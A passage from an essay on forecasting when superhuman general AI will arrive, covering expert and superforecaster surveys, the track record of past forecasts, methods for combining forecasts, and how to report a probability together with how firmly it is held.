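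The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. A different definition can't explain this, because both forecasts are about the same event. Allowing thirty more years can't make that event less likely, so some respondents must have contradicted themselves. If they had all been consistent, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high as the median for 2070.

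### LEAP in 2026

The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is larger and more recent. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the panel's eighth set of questions, answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If that happens, their median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

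Multiplying each probability by 0.8 removes the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100:

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | With no such assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' unconditional median is the year when the last column reaches 50%. That is halfway between the rows for 2050 and 2065, in about 2057 or 2058.

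Multiplying the medians gives only an approximate answer, because the product of two medians needn't be the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI an 80%, 60% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives unconditional forecasts for 2050 of 16%, 30% and 76%, with a median of 30%. An exact figure would require each panellist's answers.

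*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises the reporting of an earlier LEAP question, which asked what percentage of panellists would describe AI progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist could answer 23% either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would say "rapid" or because they saw a 23% chance that everybody would. The criticism is correct, but it doesn't affect the 80%, because the question behind that figure asked for the probability of a single event, that more than half the panel would agree.

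Superforecasters' views on AI have moved closer to the experts'. In 2022 superforecasters gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2050, and by 2026 they gave it 40% by 2047. The experts' figure for 2050 was 45.5% in the tournament and 40% in LEAP. The definitions and many of the people differ, but the same people in LEAP also answered one question twice, nine months apart, about how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap halved. The superforecasters seem to have had more to learn about AI than the experts did.

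### Old predictions and long-range forecasts

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, mostly badly. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions that gave a date for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and experts' dates looked much like non-experts'.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year about two decades away without much argument, but a weaker reason to distrust forecasts for a century. Herbert Simon's twenty-year prediction of 1965 had failed by 1985, but if he had said "within a hundred years", nobody could show he was wrong until 2065. People are also more likely to publish a prediction if the date is exciting, so the collection probably leaves out many who thought AI was 150 years away.

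Forecasts that cover decades and have known outcomes are rare. In 2023, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and three colleagues published a study of probabilities that specialists had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where expertise gave no advantage even over short periods. So expertise can still help after 25 years in some fields. But Tetlock's team deliberately chose things that change slowly, whereas AI changes quickly, and a century is four times as long.

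### How recent forecasts have turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
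| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each row favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, but all four results reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so together they are little more evidence than one result. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The forecasters weren't simply gloomy about technology in general, since both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

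Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly, as the progress they expected in six months took between six and 18. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

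The worst miss was the surveyed AI researchers' median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, which was about 28 years too late. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, according to Todd. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge and the company's Claude models proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. LEAP's experts did better in 2025, with a median forecast of 60% for AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, but a quarter of them gave less than 30%. Todd had put the chance by December 2027 at 7%.

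Not all forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the AI Futures Project's own scenario of rapid progress. By the end of 2025, the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Earlier surveys look more accurate than recent ones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey with what AI could do by 2023, and found that on the broadest view researchers had got the pace "just right".

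Forecasters' accuracy also depends on what they are asked to predict. An older Open Philanthropy analysis of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and publications. Recent forecasts have been much too low for AI's performance on tests but about right for its effect on the wider economy. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

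### Do short-term misses matter for 2126?

The tournament gave little sign that the people who did best on recent questions could be trusted on distant ones. People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. That result concerns catastrophes rather than the arrival of AGI, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a similar one for AI. Among the 421 people surveyed, those who expected AI to beat humans at every task by 2030 forecast AI's progress during 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later.

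Forecasters can agree about next year's AI benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing people. A correct forecast of the next benchmark score therefore wouldn't settle their disagreement.

A consistent error in one direction is still a reason to adjust a forecast. If AI progresses twice as fast as a forecaster assumed, the next hundred years will contain as much progress as they had expected in two hundred. Suppose they had given superhuman AI an 80% chance by 2126, an 8% chance in the century after that, and a 12% chance of arriving later or never. They should now say about 88% by 2126. If their whole 20% for "no" came from permanent bans and barriers that faster progress wouldn't overcome, they should stay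 at 80%. The same correction would move a median of 2058 to 2042.

The recent misses are a strong reason to distrust these groups' forecasts for 2035 but a weak reason to distrust their forecasts for 2126. The mathematics miss is more troubling than the others because researchers got the order of events wrong as well as the speed. In 2023 they expected solving a famous open problem to be among the last things AI would manage, but AI did it while still worse than people at much ordinary work. If they misjudged which abilities are hard for AI, they may also have misjudged the ones that remain, which could turn out to be harder or easier than they think.

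### Ways to combine forecasts

Suppose four people you trust equally put the probability of superhuman AI at 21%, 60%, 80% and 97%. You could take the mean, which is 64.5%, or the median, which is 70%, halfway between the middle two. You could also take the geometric mean of the odds. The four odds are 0.266, 1.5, 4 and 32.3, and their product is about 51.6. The fourth root of that is 2.68, and odds of 2.68 correspond to a probability of 73%.

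The last column below shows what happens if the most confident person says 99.99% instead of 97%:

| Method | Result | With 99.99% instead of 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64.5% | 65% |
| Median | 70% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 73% | 92% |
| The same, without the highest and lowest | 71% | 71% |
| Geometric mean of odds, raised to the power 1.5 | 81% | 97% |

The mean is right if you think exactly one of the four has the correct picture and you have no idea which. Unlike the other methods, it also guarantees a Brier score no worse than the average of the individual scores. If superhuman AI arrives, the mean scores 0.13 and the four people average 0.21. If it doesn't, the mean scores 0.42 and they average 0.50, while the geometric mean of odds would score 0.53.

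The median limits the influence of typing errors, jokes and people who are absurdly certain. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the current trend. However, the median ignores how far the other forecasts are from the middle. Forecasts of 59%, 60%, 80% and 81% would also have a median of 70%, and most people would feel they had learned more from those four than from the original ones.

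The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it fits with Bayes' rule. If all four people see new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, you can combine their forecasts and then update, or let each person update and then combine. The geometric mean gives 89% either way. The ordinary mean gives 84% if you combine first and 79% if you update first, though the evidence is the same. The drawback of the geometric mean is that extreme forecasts have a large effect on it. One person who says 99.99% moves the result from 73% to 92%, and one who says 0% would bring it down to zero, however many others disagreed. The geometric mean is therefore a poor choice for a group in which some people say "99.99%" when they only mean that they are quite sure.

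### Pushing the result towards the extremes

The table's last row shows an adjustment called extremising, which moves a combined forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than one. It makes sense when each person holds a different piece of the evidence. In the example of the chip engineers and the arms treaties, both people were at 86%, so any average of their forecasts would also be 86%, but their combined evidence supported 90%. Tetlock's team in the geopolitical tournaments of the 2010s found that extremising made its combined forecasts more accurate.

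Extremising, which means moving a combined forecast further from 50%, works much less well when the forecasters have all read the same things. Four people who got their views from the same METR report are no more reliable together than one of them would be alone. If they also share a bias, extremising makes the combined forecast worse.

Another problem is that 50% may be the wrong point to push forecasts away from. Suppose the same two people share public evidence that puts the probability at 80%, but each has private evidence against, with a likelihood ratio of 0.75. Each now says 75%. Their combined odds should be 4 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. The usual adjustment would instead give a figure above 75%, because it raises any forecast over 50% even when the private evidence favours "no". The direction of the adjustment should depend on whether people moved up or down from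 the probability based on shared evidence, and for superhuman AI nobody agrees on what that probability was.

Which people you include matters more than how many. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI forecasting programs and ten professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best programs lost by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is practically a tie, but a team of all 274 programs lost by 12.08. Scores show who forecasts best on questions that are answered quickly, but nobody has a score for hundred-year forecasts.

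The forecaster could also ask an AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that the next task is to find out how quickly this skill declines on other kinds. A question about 2126 is very different from the traditional kind. An AI's answer would also draw on the same surveys and essays the forecaster has read, so it would be more useful for finding mistakes in the calculation than as a separate estimate.

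### Who becomes an expert

Surveys of AI researchers leave out everyone who considered the field and chose something else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the subject, warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

Self-selection into AI research could have a large effect on surveys of researchers' forecasts. Suppose half of 1,000 computing students expect superhuman AI within a century. If 20% of the believers and 5% of the doubters go into AI research, the field gains 100 believers and 25 doubters. A survey of these new researchers would find that 80% expect superhuman AI, compared with 50% of the students, even though they have not yet learned anything from working in the field. AI Impacts checked that the people who answered its survey resembled those it had invited, but this check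 can't detect self-selection that happened years before the invitations.

According to Hadshar, some teams in the tournament argued for earlier dates on the grounds that people who have spent a lot of time thinking about AI timelines tend to expect AGI sooner. The thinking may have persuaded those people, but people who already believed AGI was close would also have had more reason to spend time on it.

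The best available way to check whether career choice explains the optimism among AI researchers is to ask experts who didn't choose their career because of AI. In LEAP, the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists differed little, and the differences were rarely statistically significant, so I doubt that career choice explains most of the optimism. But this isn't conclusive, because an economist who agrees to answer questions about AI every month is probably more interested in it than most economists.

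Some groups are much less representative than this. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters mostly came through the social media posts and newsletter of a website about AI, and half of them expected AI to do every task better than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks were very accurate, but their median date for superhuman AI mainly reflects how they were recruited.

Selection also affects superforecasters, but in the other direction. Murphy and colleagues explain that most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run for American intelligence agencies. Its questions were largely geopolitical, and on such questions little usually changes. Even in the persuasion tournament, a rule that always predicted no change did better than the individual forecasters. People who have succeeded by expecting little change will tend to be slow to notice a fast-changing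 technology, as the superforecasters were with AI.

Company leaders have a financial motive to say superhuman AI is near, because that belief attracts investors. Many LEAP experts rejected the leaders' dates of 2026 to 2029. But the leaders see models months before anyone else, and by Todd's reckoning their short-term forecasts have been the most accurate. Their motive to exaggerate is a reason to check their record, which has held up better than most people expected.

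### Using the panel's 80%

The illustrative forecaster leaves out the numbers from Ord, Erdil and the AI Futures Project, having already used their arguments when updating on AI progress. They also leave out the 2022 tournament, because it is out of date and its superforecasters came from the same pool as LEAP's. That leaves the LEAP experts' 80%.

LEAP's question ends in 2100, 26 years before the forecaster's does. The extra years and the progress in AI since May 2026 should raise the figure, while LEAP's easier definition of AGI should lower it. The forecaster can't measure any of these adjustments and assumes they cancel out.

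They give the panel a quarter of the weight. Its members know things about chips, companies and governments that the forecaster doesn't, but most of their evidence is public and already in the forecaster's 86%. With odds of 6 for the forecaster and 4 for the panel, the weighted geometric mean is:

6^0.75 × 4^0.25 ≈ 5.4, or 84%

As before, the figures are only illustrative. The choice of weight hardly matters here, because even equal weights would have given 83%. It would matter a great deal for someone whose own estimate was 20%, and that person should find out which of the panel's beliefs they don't share before averaging.

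## Reporting the number and how firmly it is held

The illustrative forecaster has arrived at 84% and now wants to tell other people. They have to choose between words and numbers, decide how many digits and dates to give, and explain how easily the figure could change. (The figures still only show the method and aren't a recommended forecast.)

### Words or numbers

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that agreed the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members,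 and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20, so they had all approved the phrase without agreeing on whether an attack was more likely than not.

Kent drew up a table that assigned probabilities to five phrases. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", complained that this gave language a bogus precision, and he never got the table adopted. He agreed with them that many readers will miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer picks the word. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

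The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did adopt such a table, in which "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very likely" means one above 90%. To test whether readers understand these terms, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the 2007 report, a few slightly altered, and asked what probability the authors had meant. A quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

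Some of the volunteers could open the IPCC's table with one click, but they did only slightly better than those who never saw it. Printing the numbers beside each word helped more, cutting the share of answers outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Even then, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 17%, compared with 33% without the numbers, although the sentence gave a figure below 10%. A few of the altered sentences contained confusing double negatives, but the volunteers read the terms much the same way across sentences.

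Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a later survey that collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. He reports that in every sample people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. He recommends printing a numerical range with the term every time.

The forecaster's 84% is "probable" in Kent's table, "likely" in the IPCC's, and "very likely" on a seven-step scale from the US National Intelligence Council, where that term covers roughly 72% to 85%. Before considering the expert panel, the forecaster's estimate was 86%, which is "almost certain" on the Council's scale. In words alone, the two-point change would have sounded like a change of mind. The forecaster should give the number and add a word only if it makes the sentence easier to read.

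### How many digits

Critics usually complain that numerical probabilities look more exact than the judgement behind them. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on government intelligence work, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider category, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

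| Number of categories | Comparable wording | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | "Unlikely", "likely", "very likely" and so on | 2% | 40% |
| 3 | Low, moderate or high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| 2 | "We believe" or "we doubt" | 31% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were close to zero. If someone says 98% and the event happens, their Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to about 93%, the middle of the top seventh of the scale, raises the score to 0.005, which is 13 times as high but still excellent. The superforecasters' median losses were smaller, at 10%, 55% and 142%. On average, a superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability. An hour of training in probability helped people make finer distinctions, while education and skill with numbers made no detectable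 difference.

The expected cost of rounding is easy to work out. If the right probability is p and you report q, your expected Brier score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If the right probability is p and you report q, your expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. Rounding affects only the second term. If 84% is right, saying 80% adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to an expected score of 0.134, which makes it about 1% worse. Saying only "probably", which a reader might take as 75%, makes it 6% worse.

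These results may not apply to a forecast for 2126. The tournament's forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and a century is about 480 times as long. Friedman and colleagues found that precision improved accuracy at every time horizon in their data, but they warn that the data can't cover forecasts several years ahead. Over a century, the 84% could easily be wrong by 20 points, which would produce 25 times the squared error of rounding it to 80%.

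Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that you shouldn't round, however unsure you are, because rounding throws away information. That information can matter to someone who uses the forecast in a further calculation. Rounding 84% to 80% raises the probability of no superhuman AI from 16% to 20%, so a plan that is useful only in that case looks a quarter more valuable.

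Lewis is right about whole percentages, but forecasts should rarely be more precise than that. The forecaster's calculation gives 84.4%, and giving the panel a weight of 30% instead of 25% would make it 84.2%. Since the weight was a guess, the decimal place isn't useful and might lead readers who don't know this to think the figure was measured. Decimals are worth giving only near 0% and 100%. The odds at 99.9% are about ten times the odds at 99%, whereas 84.9% and 84% are practically the same forecast.

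Extreme figures need the most care, though. When Friedman and colleagues used the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes false certainty, rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates towards the middle slightly improved their scores. Someone about to report 99% should probably worry more about whether they are really that confident than about losing a digit to rounding.

### One date or several

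Two people can both give superhuman AI an 84% chance by 2126 and disagree about almost everything that matters to somebody alive now. One might give it 70% by 2035 and the other 5%. The forecaster should therefore report probabilities for several dates. They take the forecast they made with 20 chips, keep its shape, and scale it up so that the total by 2126 is 84%:

| Superhuman general AI arrives | Probability |
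|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 16% |
| By the end of 2040 | 42% |
| By the end of 2060 | 63% |
| By the end of 2100 | 79% |
| By the end of 2126 | 84% |
| After 2126 | 10% |
| Never | 6% |

The last two rows split the remaining 16%. "Never" covers human extinction, a permanent ban and the possibility that machines can't achieve superhuman general intelligence, while "after 2126" covers delays that eventually end. The forecaster has thought much less about this split than about the 16% total, and should say so.

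A headline would probably reduce the table to one year. If the probability rises steadily between 2040 and 2060, it passes 50% in about 2048, but "superhuman AI expected in 2048" leaves out the one-in-six chance that it won't arrive by 2126. There is no average arrival date to report instead, because any chance that it never arrives makes the average wait infinite.

Other people can also score the early rows, since in 2031 everyone will know whether the AI arrived by the end of 2030. One result won't prove much, though if the AI hasn't arrived, that might count heavily against a forecaster who had said 95%.

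### Two ways to be at 50%

In an example much like Alexander's, one coin has come up heads in about half of ten thousand tosses, and another is bent so that it favors one side, but you don't know which. You give both a 50% probability of heads. If the next three tosses of each coin are heads, your estimate will stay at 50% for the well-tested coin and rise a lot for the bent one.

In 1977 the philosopher Brian Skyrms called this property resilience and proposed a way to measure it. You list facts you might learn, leaving out any that would settle the question, and work out what your probability would be after learning each one or any combination of them. Resilience is 1 minus the largest difference between any of those probabilities and your present one.

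If the list is the possible outcomes of three tosses, the well-tested coin has a resilience of practically 1, because no outcome noticeably changes your probability of heads. For the bent coin, Laplace's rule moves that probability from 0.5 to 0.8 after three heads, or to 0.2 after three tails. The largest change is 0.3, so the resilience is 0.7.

The answer depends on the list. If the list included a thousand tosses, the bent coin's resilience would be close to 0.5. A forecaster who calls their estimate "fairly firm" should therefore say what it is firm against, such as another week of thought or another year of news.

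Lewis suggests reporting resilience in ordinary language. You give your best guess, say 37%, and add that with another hour's thought you would expect it to go up or down by a factor of two. A probability of 84% can't double, so here the factor of two should apply to the odds. Halving the forecaster's odds of 5.4 to 1 gives a probability of 73%, and doubling them gives 92%.

The forecaster can be more specific by imagining December 2027:

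| What happens in 2027 | Chance | Forecaster's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI arrives | 4% | 100% |
| Progress continues about as expected | 80% | 86% |
| Progress stalls, or the major powers agree on a strict ban | 16% | 70% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, has to equal the present credence, and it does (4% + 68.8% + 11.2% = 84%). The average size of the change is about four and a half points. The most likely change is a small rise, and the main risk is a large fall. Reporting only "84%" or "roughly 84%" would leave this out.

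A credence can be resilient without being good, for example because the person holding it never listens to objections. People who give too narrow a range for the population of Canada will probably also underestimate how much their own views will move. A forecaster can at least check this within a year, by writing down such a table for twenty questions and then seeing whether their views moved more than they expected.

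### Having a range instead of a number

Some philosophers think you shouldn't have a single number at all when the evidence is this thin. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example that makes this view tempting. A stranger in the street pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. You have no statistics on such bags, and no symmetry to appeal to, for estimating the probability that the next item is toothpaste. It seems silly to answer "54%", and more natural to have a credence that spans a range, perhaps from 10% to 80%.

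The statistician Peter Walley held that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence, to reflect the lack of information. The philosopher James Joyce called imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On their view, even someone with unlimited time and computing power would be wrong to settle on one number if the evidence didn't single one out.

The standard way to represent such a state of mind is a set of probability functions, each a complete and consistent assignment of probabilities. You update each function on new evidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose your set for superhuman AI by 2126 runs from 70% to 95%, and you learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3 in its favor. The odds at the lower end rise from 2.3:1 to 7:1, or about 88%, and those at the upper end rise from 19:1 to 57:1, or about 98%.

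The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* warns that the two ends of the range don't fully describe the belief. For example, you might report 60% to 90% for arrival by 2100 and 70% to 95% for arrival by 2126. Taken separately, those ranges allow 90% for 2100 and 70% for 2126, which is impossible. No member of your set contains that combination, but a reader who sees only the ranges can't tell which figures belong together.

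Ordinary evidence can never narrow a range of 0% to 100%, which someone who feels completely ignorant might choose. Evidence multiplies the odds, so odds of zero stay at zero, and certainty can't move either. A person who chose this range in 1956 would still have it today, despite all the progress in AI since then.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is that people with imprecise credences can turn down free money. His example is about rain, but the stakes can be changed to suit someone whose credence in superhuman AI runs from 70% to 95%. Suppose this person cares only about money and doesn't mind waiting a century for payment. You offer them Bet A and then immediately Bet B, and they know in advance that both offers are coming.

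| | If superhuman AI arrives by 2126 | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $15 | Win $85 |
| Bet B | Win $20 | Lose $80 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Anyone with a precise credence below 85% should take Bet A, and anyone with one above 80% should take Bet B. Every number meets at least one of these conditions, so nobody with a precise credence should turn down both.

For the person with the range, bet A gains $15 on average if the probability is 70% and loses $10 if it is 95%, while bet B loses $10 at 70% and gains $15 at 95%. Many of the rules philosophers have proposed for acting on a range would let this person refuse either bet. The person can therefore refuse A, then B, and end up with nothing, when taking both would have secured a certain $5.

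One repair is to require the person to bet as if their credence were the midpoint, 82.5%. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to justify an exact credence, it is hard to see how it could justify an exact price. Another repair is to forbid refusing both bets in a row, but then whether the person may refuse B depends on whether they just refused A, even though B pays the same either way. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise credences.

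Several philosophers have disagreed. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend choosing the option whose worst expected result is best. A person who follows this rule and thinks ahead will see that if they take A, they will also take B, because the two together guarantee $5. If they refuse A, they will refuse B too, because B alone has an expected loss of $10 at one end of the range. Since $5 is better than nothing, they take A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that this rule escapes his argument, but adds that it has a strange drawback, since it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

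Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga has not made his case, and *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* argues that Elga assumes too much about what rationality demands in a series of choices. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, treats an imprecise credence as vague, just as it is vague how few hairs make a man bald. This suggests a reply to Elga. Refusing both bets is definitely a mistake, because you should take at least one however you make the vague credence exact, but neither refusal is definitely a mistake on its own.

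Elga's argument therefore rules out some ways of acting on a range, but not having one. It also applies to perfectly rational people, and the forecaster isn't perfectly rational. Using the probability wheel, the forecaster switched tickets at 76% coming from one end and at 84% from the other. They evidently had a band of indecision about eight points wide, though they could still pick a number when they had to.

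In a report, a single number with a note on how firmly the forecaster holds it is usually better than a range. Readers can see which way the forecaster leans within the range, and they can calculate with the number. A forecaster who can't choose between 75% and 90% should report the range, as long as they explain that this is what they mean by it.

### Four meanings of "70% to 95%"

Readers often can't tell what a range of probabilities means. In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that each of his estimates of existential risk "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". He might have meant that more evidence could change his mind by that much, or that other sensible people would give such figures, or that his assumptions could be off. A range of "70% to 95%" for superhuman AI could mean any of these:

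| Meaning | How the forecaster would spell it out |
|---|---|
| A set of credences | "I can't justify choosing any one number between 70% and 95%." |
| Expected movement | "I'm at 84%, and there is an 80% chance that I'll be between 70% and 95% after another year." |
| Disagreement | "The middle half of the people I asked gave answers from 70% to 95%." |
| Different assumptions | "My calculation gives 70% with cautious inputs and 95% with bold ones." |

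You can't infer how firmly people hold their estimates from how much those estimates differ. Four people might say 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% and all refuse to change their estimates. A panel could also agree on 84% after reading the same article and all change their minds next week.

Results under different assumptions are the easiest to mistake for something else. The forecaster's likelihood ratio for AI progress could reasonably have been anything from 5 to 100, and after averaging with the panel as before, those two values give 72% and 96%. The forecaster hasn't said how probable each ratio is, so this range isn't a margin of error, although it looks like one. With those probabilities, they could combine the results into one number. For instance, ratios of 5, 20 and 100 gave 69%, 90% and 98% before any later corrections, and weighting these by a quarter, a half and a quarter gives 87%. Someone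 with a set of credences, by contrast, refuses to supply such weights because they think the evidence doesn't justify any.

Superhuman AI will either have arrived by 2126 or not, so the outcome will correspond to 100% or 0%, both of which are outside the range of 70% to 95%. The range is easy to misread as one that should contain the eventual result, as a range for next year's inflation can contain the figure that statisticians later publish.

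### What to disclose

Kent's office once had to produce tables about weapons that did not exist yet, based on little more than assumptions. Because a table can get separated from the text around it, the office printed a warning across these in red not to use them without the cautionary passages. Forecasts of superhuman AI get separated from their caveats all the time, so the most important ones should be in the same sentence as the number. A full report should contain:

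- The definition of the AI, including whether physical work counts and who decides. Budescu and colleagues point out that people can disagree about a forecast just because they have different events in mind.
- The end date, and the date of the forecast. An estimate from early 2026 is already old.
- Any conditions, such as the absence of a ban or war, ideally with the unconditional figure as well.
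- The methods and main inputs, with the weakest one clearly marked. It helps to say whether more research could improve it or whether everyone just has to wait.
- The forecaster's own judgement before and after taking account of other people's.
- How firm the number is, and what would change it.

People often leave out the probability they held before deferring to others, and this can mislead readers badly. Suppose someone's own estimate is 20%, but they give equal weight to a panel's 80% and report 50%. (The odds are 0.25 and 4, and their geometric mean is 1.) A reader who averages this 50% with the same panel's estimate will count the panel twice. The reader also won't learn that a careful person estimated 20% from the evidence, which might be the most interesting thing in the report.

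### A poor report and a good one

The forecaster could summarise months of work like this:

> Experts agree that AGI is highly likely this century (70–95%).

Almost every part of this sentence is a problem. "AGI" has no fixed meaning, and "this century" could end in 2100 or 2126. The range could mean any of the four things above. One person made the estimate, mostly from their own guesses, and 80% was only the median of the panel they consulted, whose members disagreed. Readers also can't tell what evidence would change the forecast.

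Here is a better version, with the same illustrative figures:

> I think there is an 84% chance that by the end of 2126 somebody will have built an AI system that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. I made this forecast in December 2026. It doesn't cover physical work, and it allows for bans, wars and other disasters. The exact question and the rules for judging it are attached. For earlier dates, I give 16% by the end of 2030, 42% by 2040, 63% by 2060 and 79% by 2100. I give a 10% chance that it arrives after 2126 and 6% that it never does, but I have thought less about how to split those. I started at 21%, based on how often ambitious research succeeds, and moved to 31% after considering analogies such as flight and fusion. I rose to 86% after considering recent AI progress and checking the result against my intuition. I then gave a quarter of the weight to an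 expert panel whose median was 80% for a somewhat easier target by 2100, which brought me to 84%. The weakest step is my guess that AI as good as today's is about 13 times as probable if superhuman AI arrives by 2126 as if it doesn't. A ratio of 5 would have given 72%, and a ratio of 100 would have given 96%. If progress continues as I expect, I'll probably be at about 86% a year from now. A long stall or a strict ban by the major powers would bring me down to about 70%.

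This report is about 25 times as long as the poor one, and a newspaper will probably print only its first sentence. That sentence still includes the number, the end date and a definition of the AI, and "I think" marks it as one person's judgement.

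## Whether such a number can guide decisions

Suppose a government minister asks what to do about the forecaster's illustrative 84%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think nobody can justify these estimates, though they don't object in principle to putting probabilities on one-off events. Much of their argument might also apply to estimates of the chance that superhuman AI will arrive.

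### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

To convince a sceptic, a forecaster can point to past cases, as a car insurer does, or to a theory, as a poker player does when calculating the chance of a flush from the cards in the deck. Without either, the forecaster can only ask the sceptic to trust their judgement.

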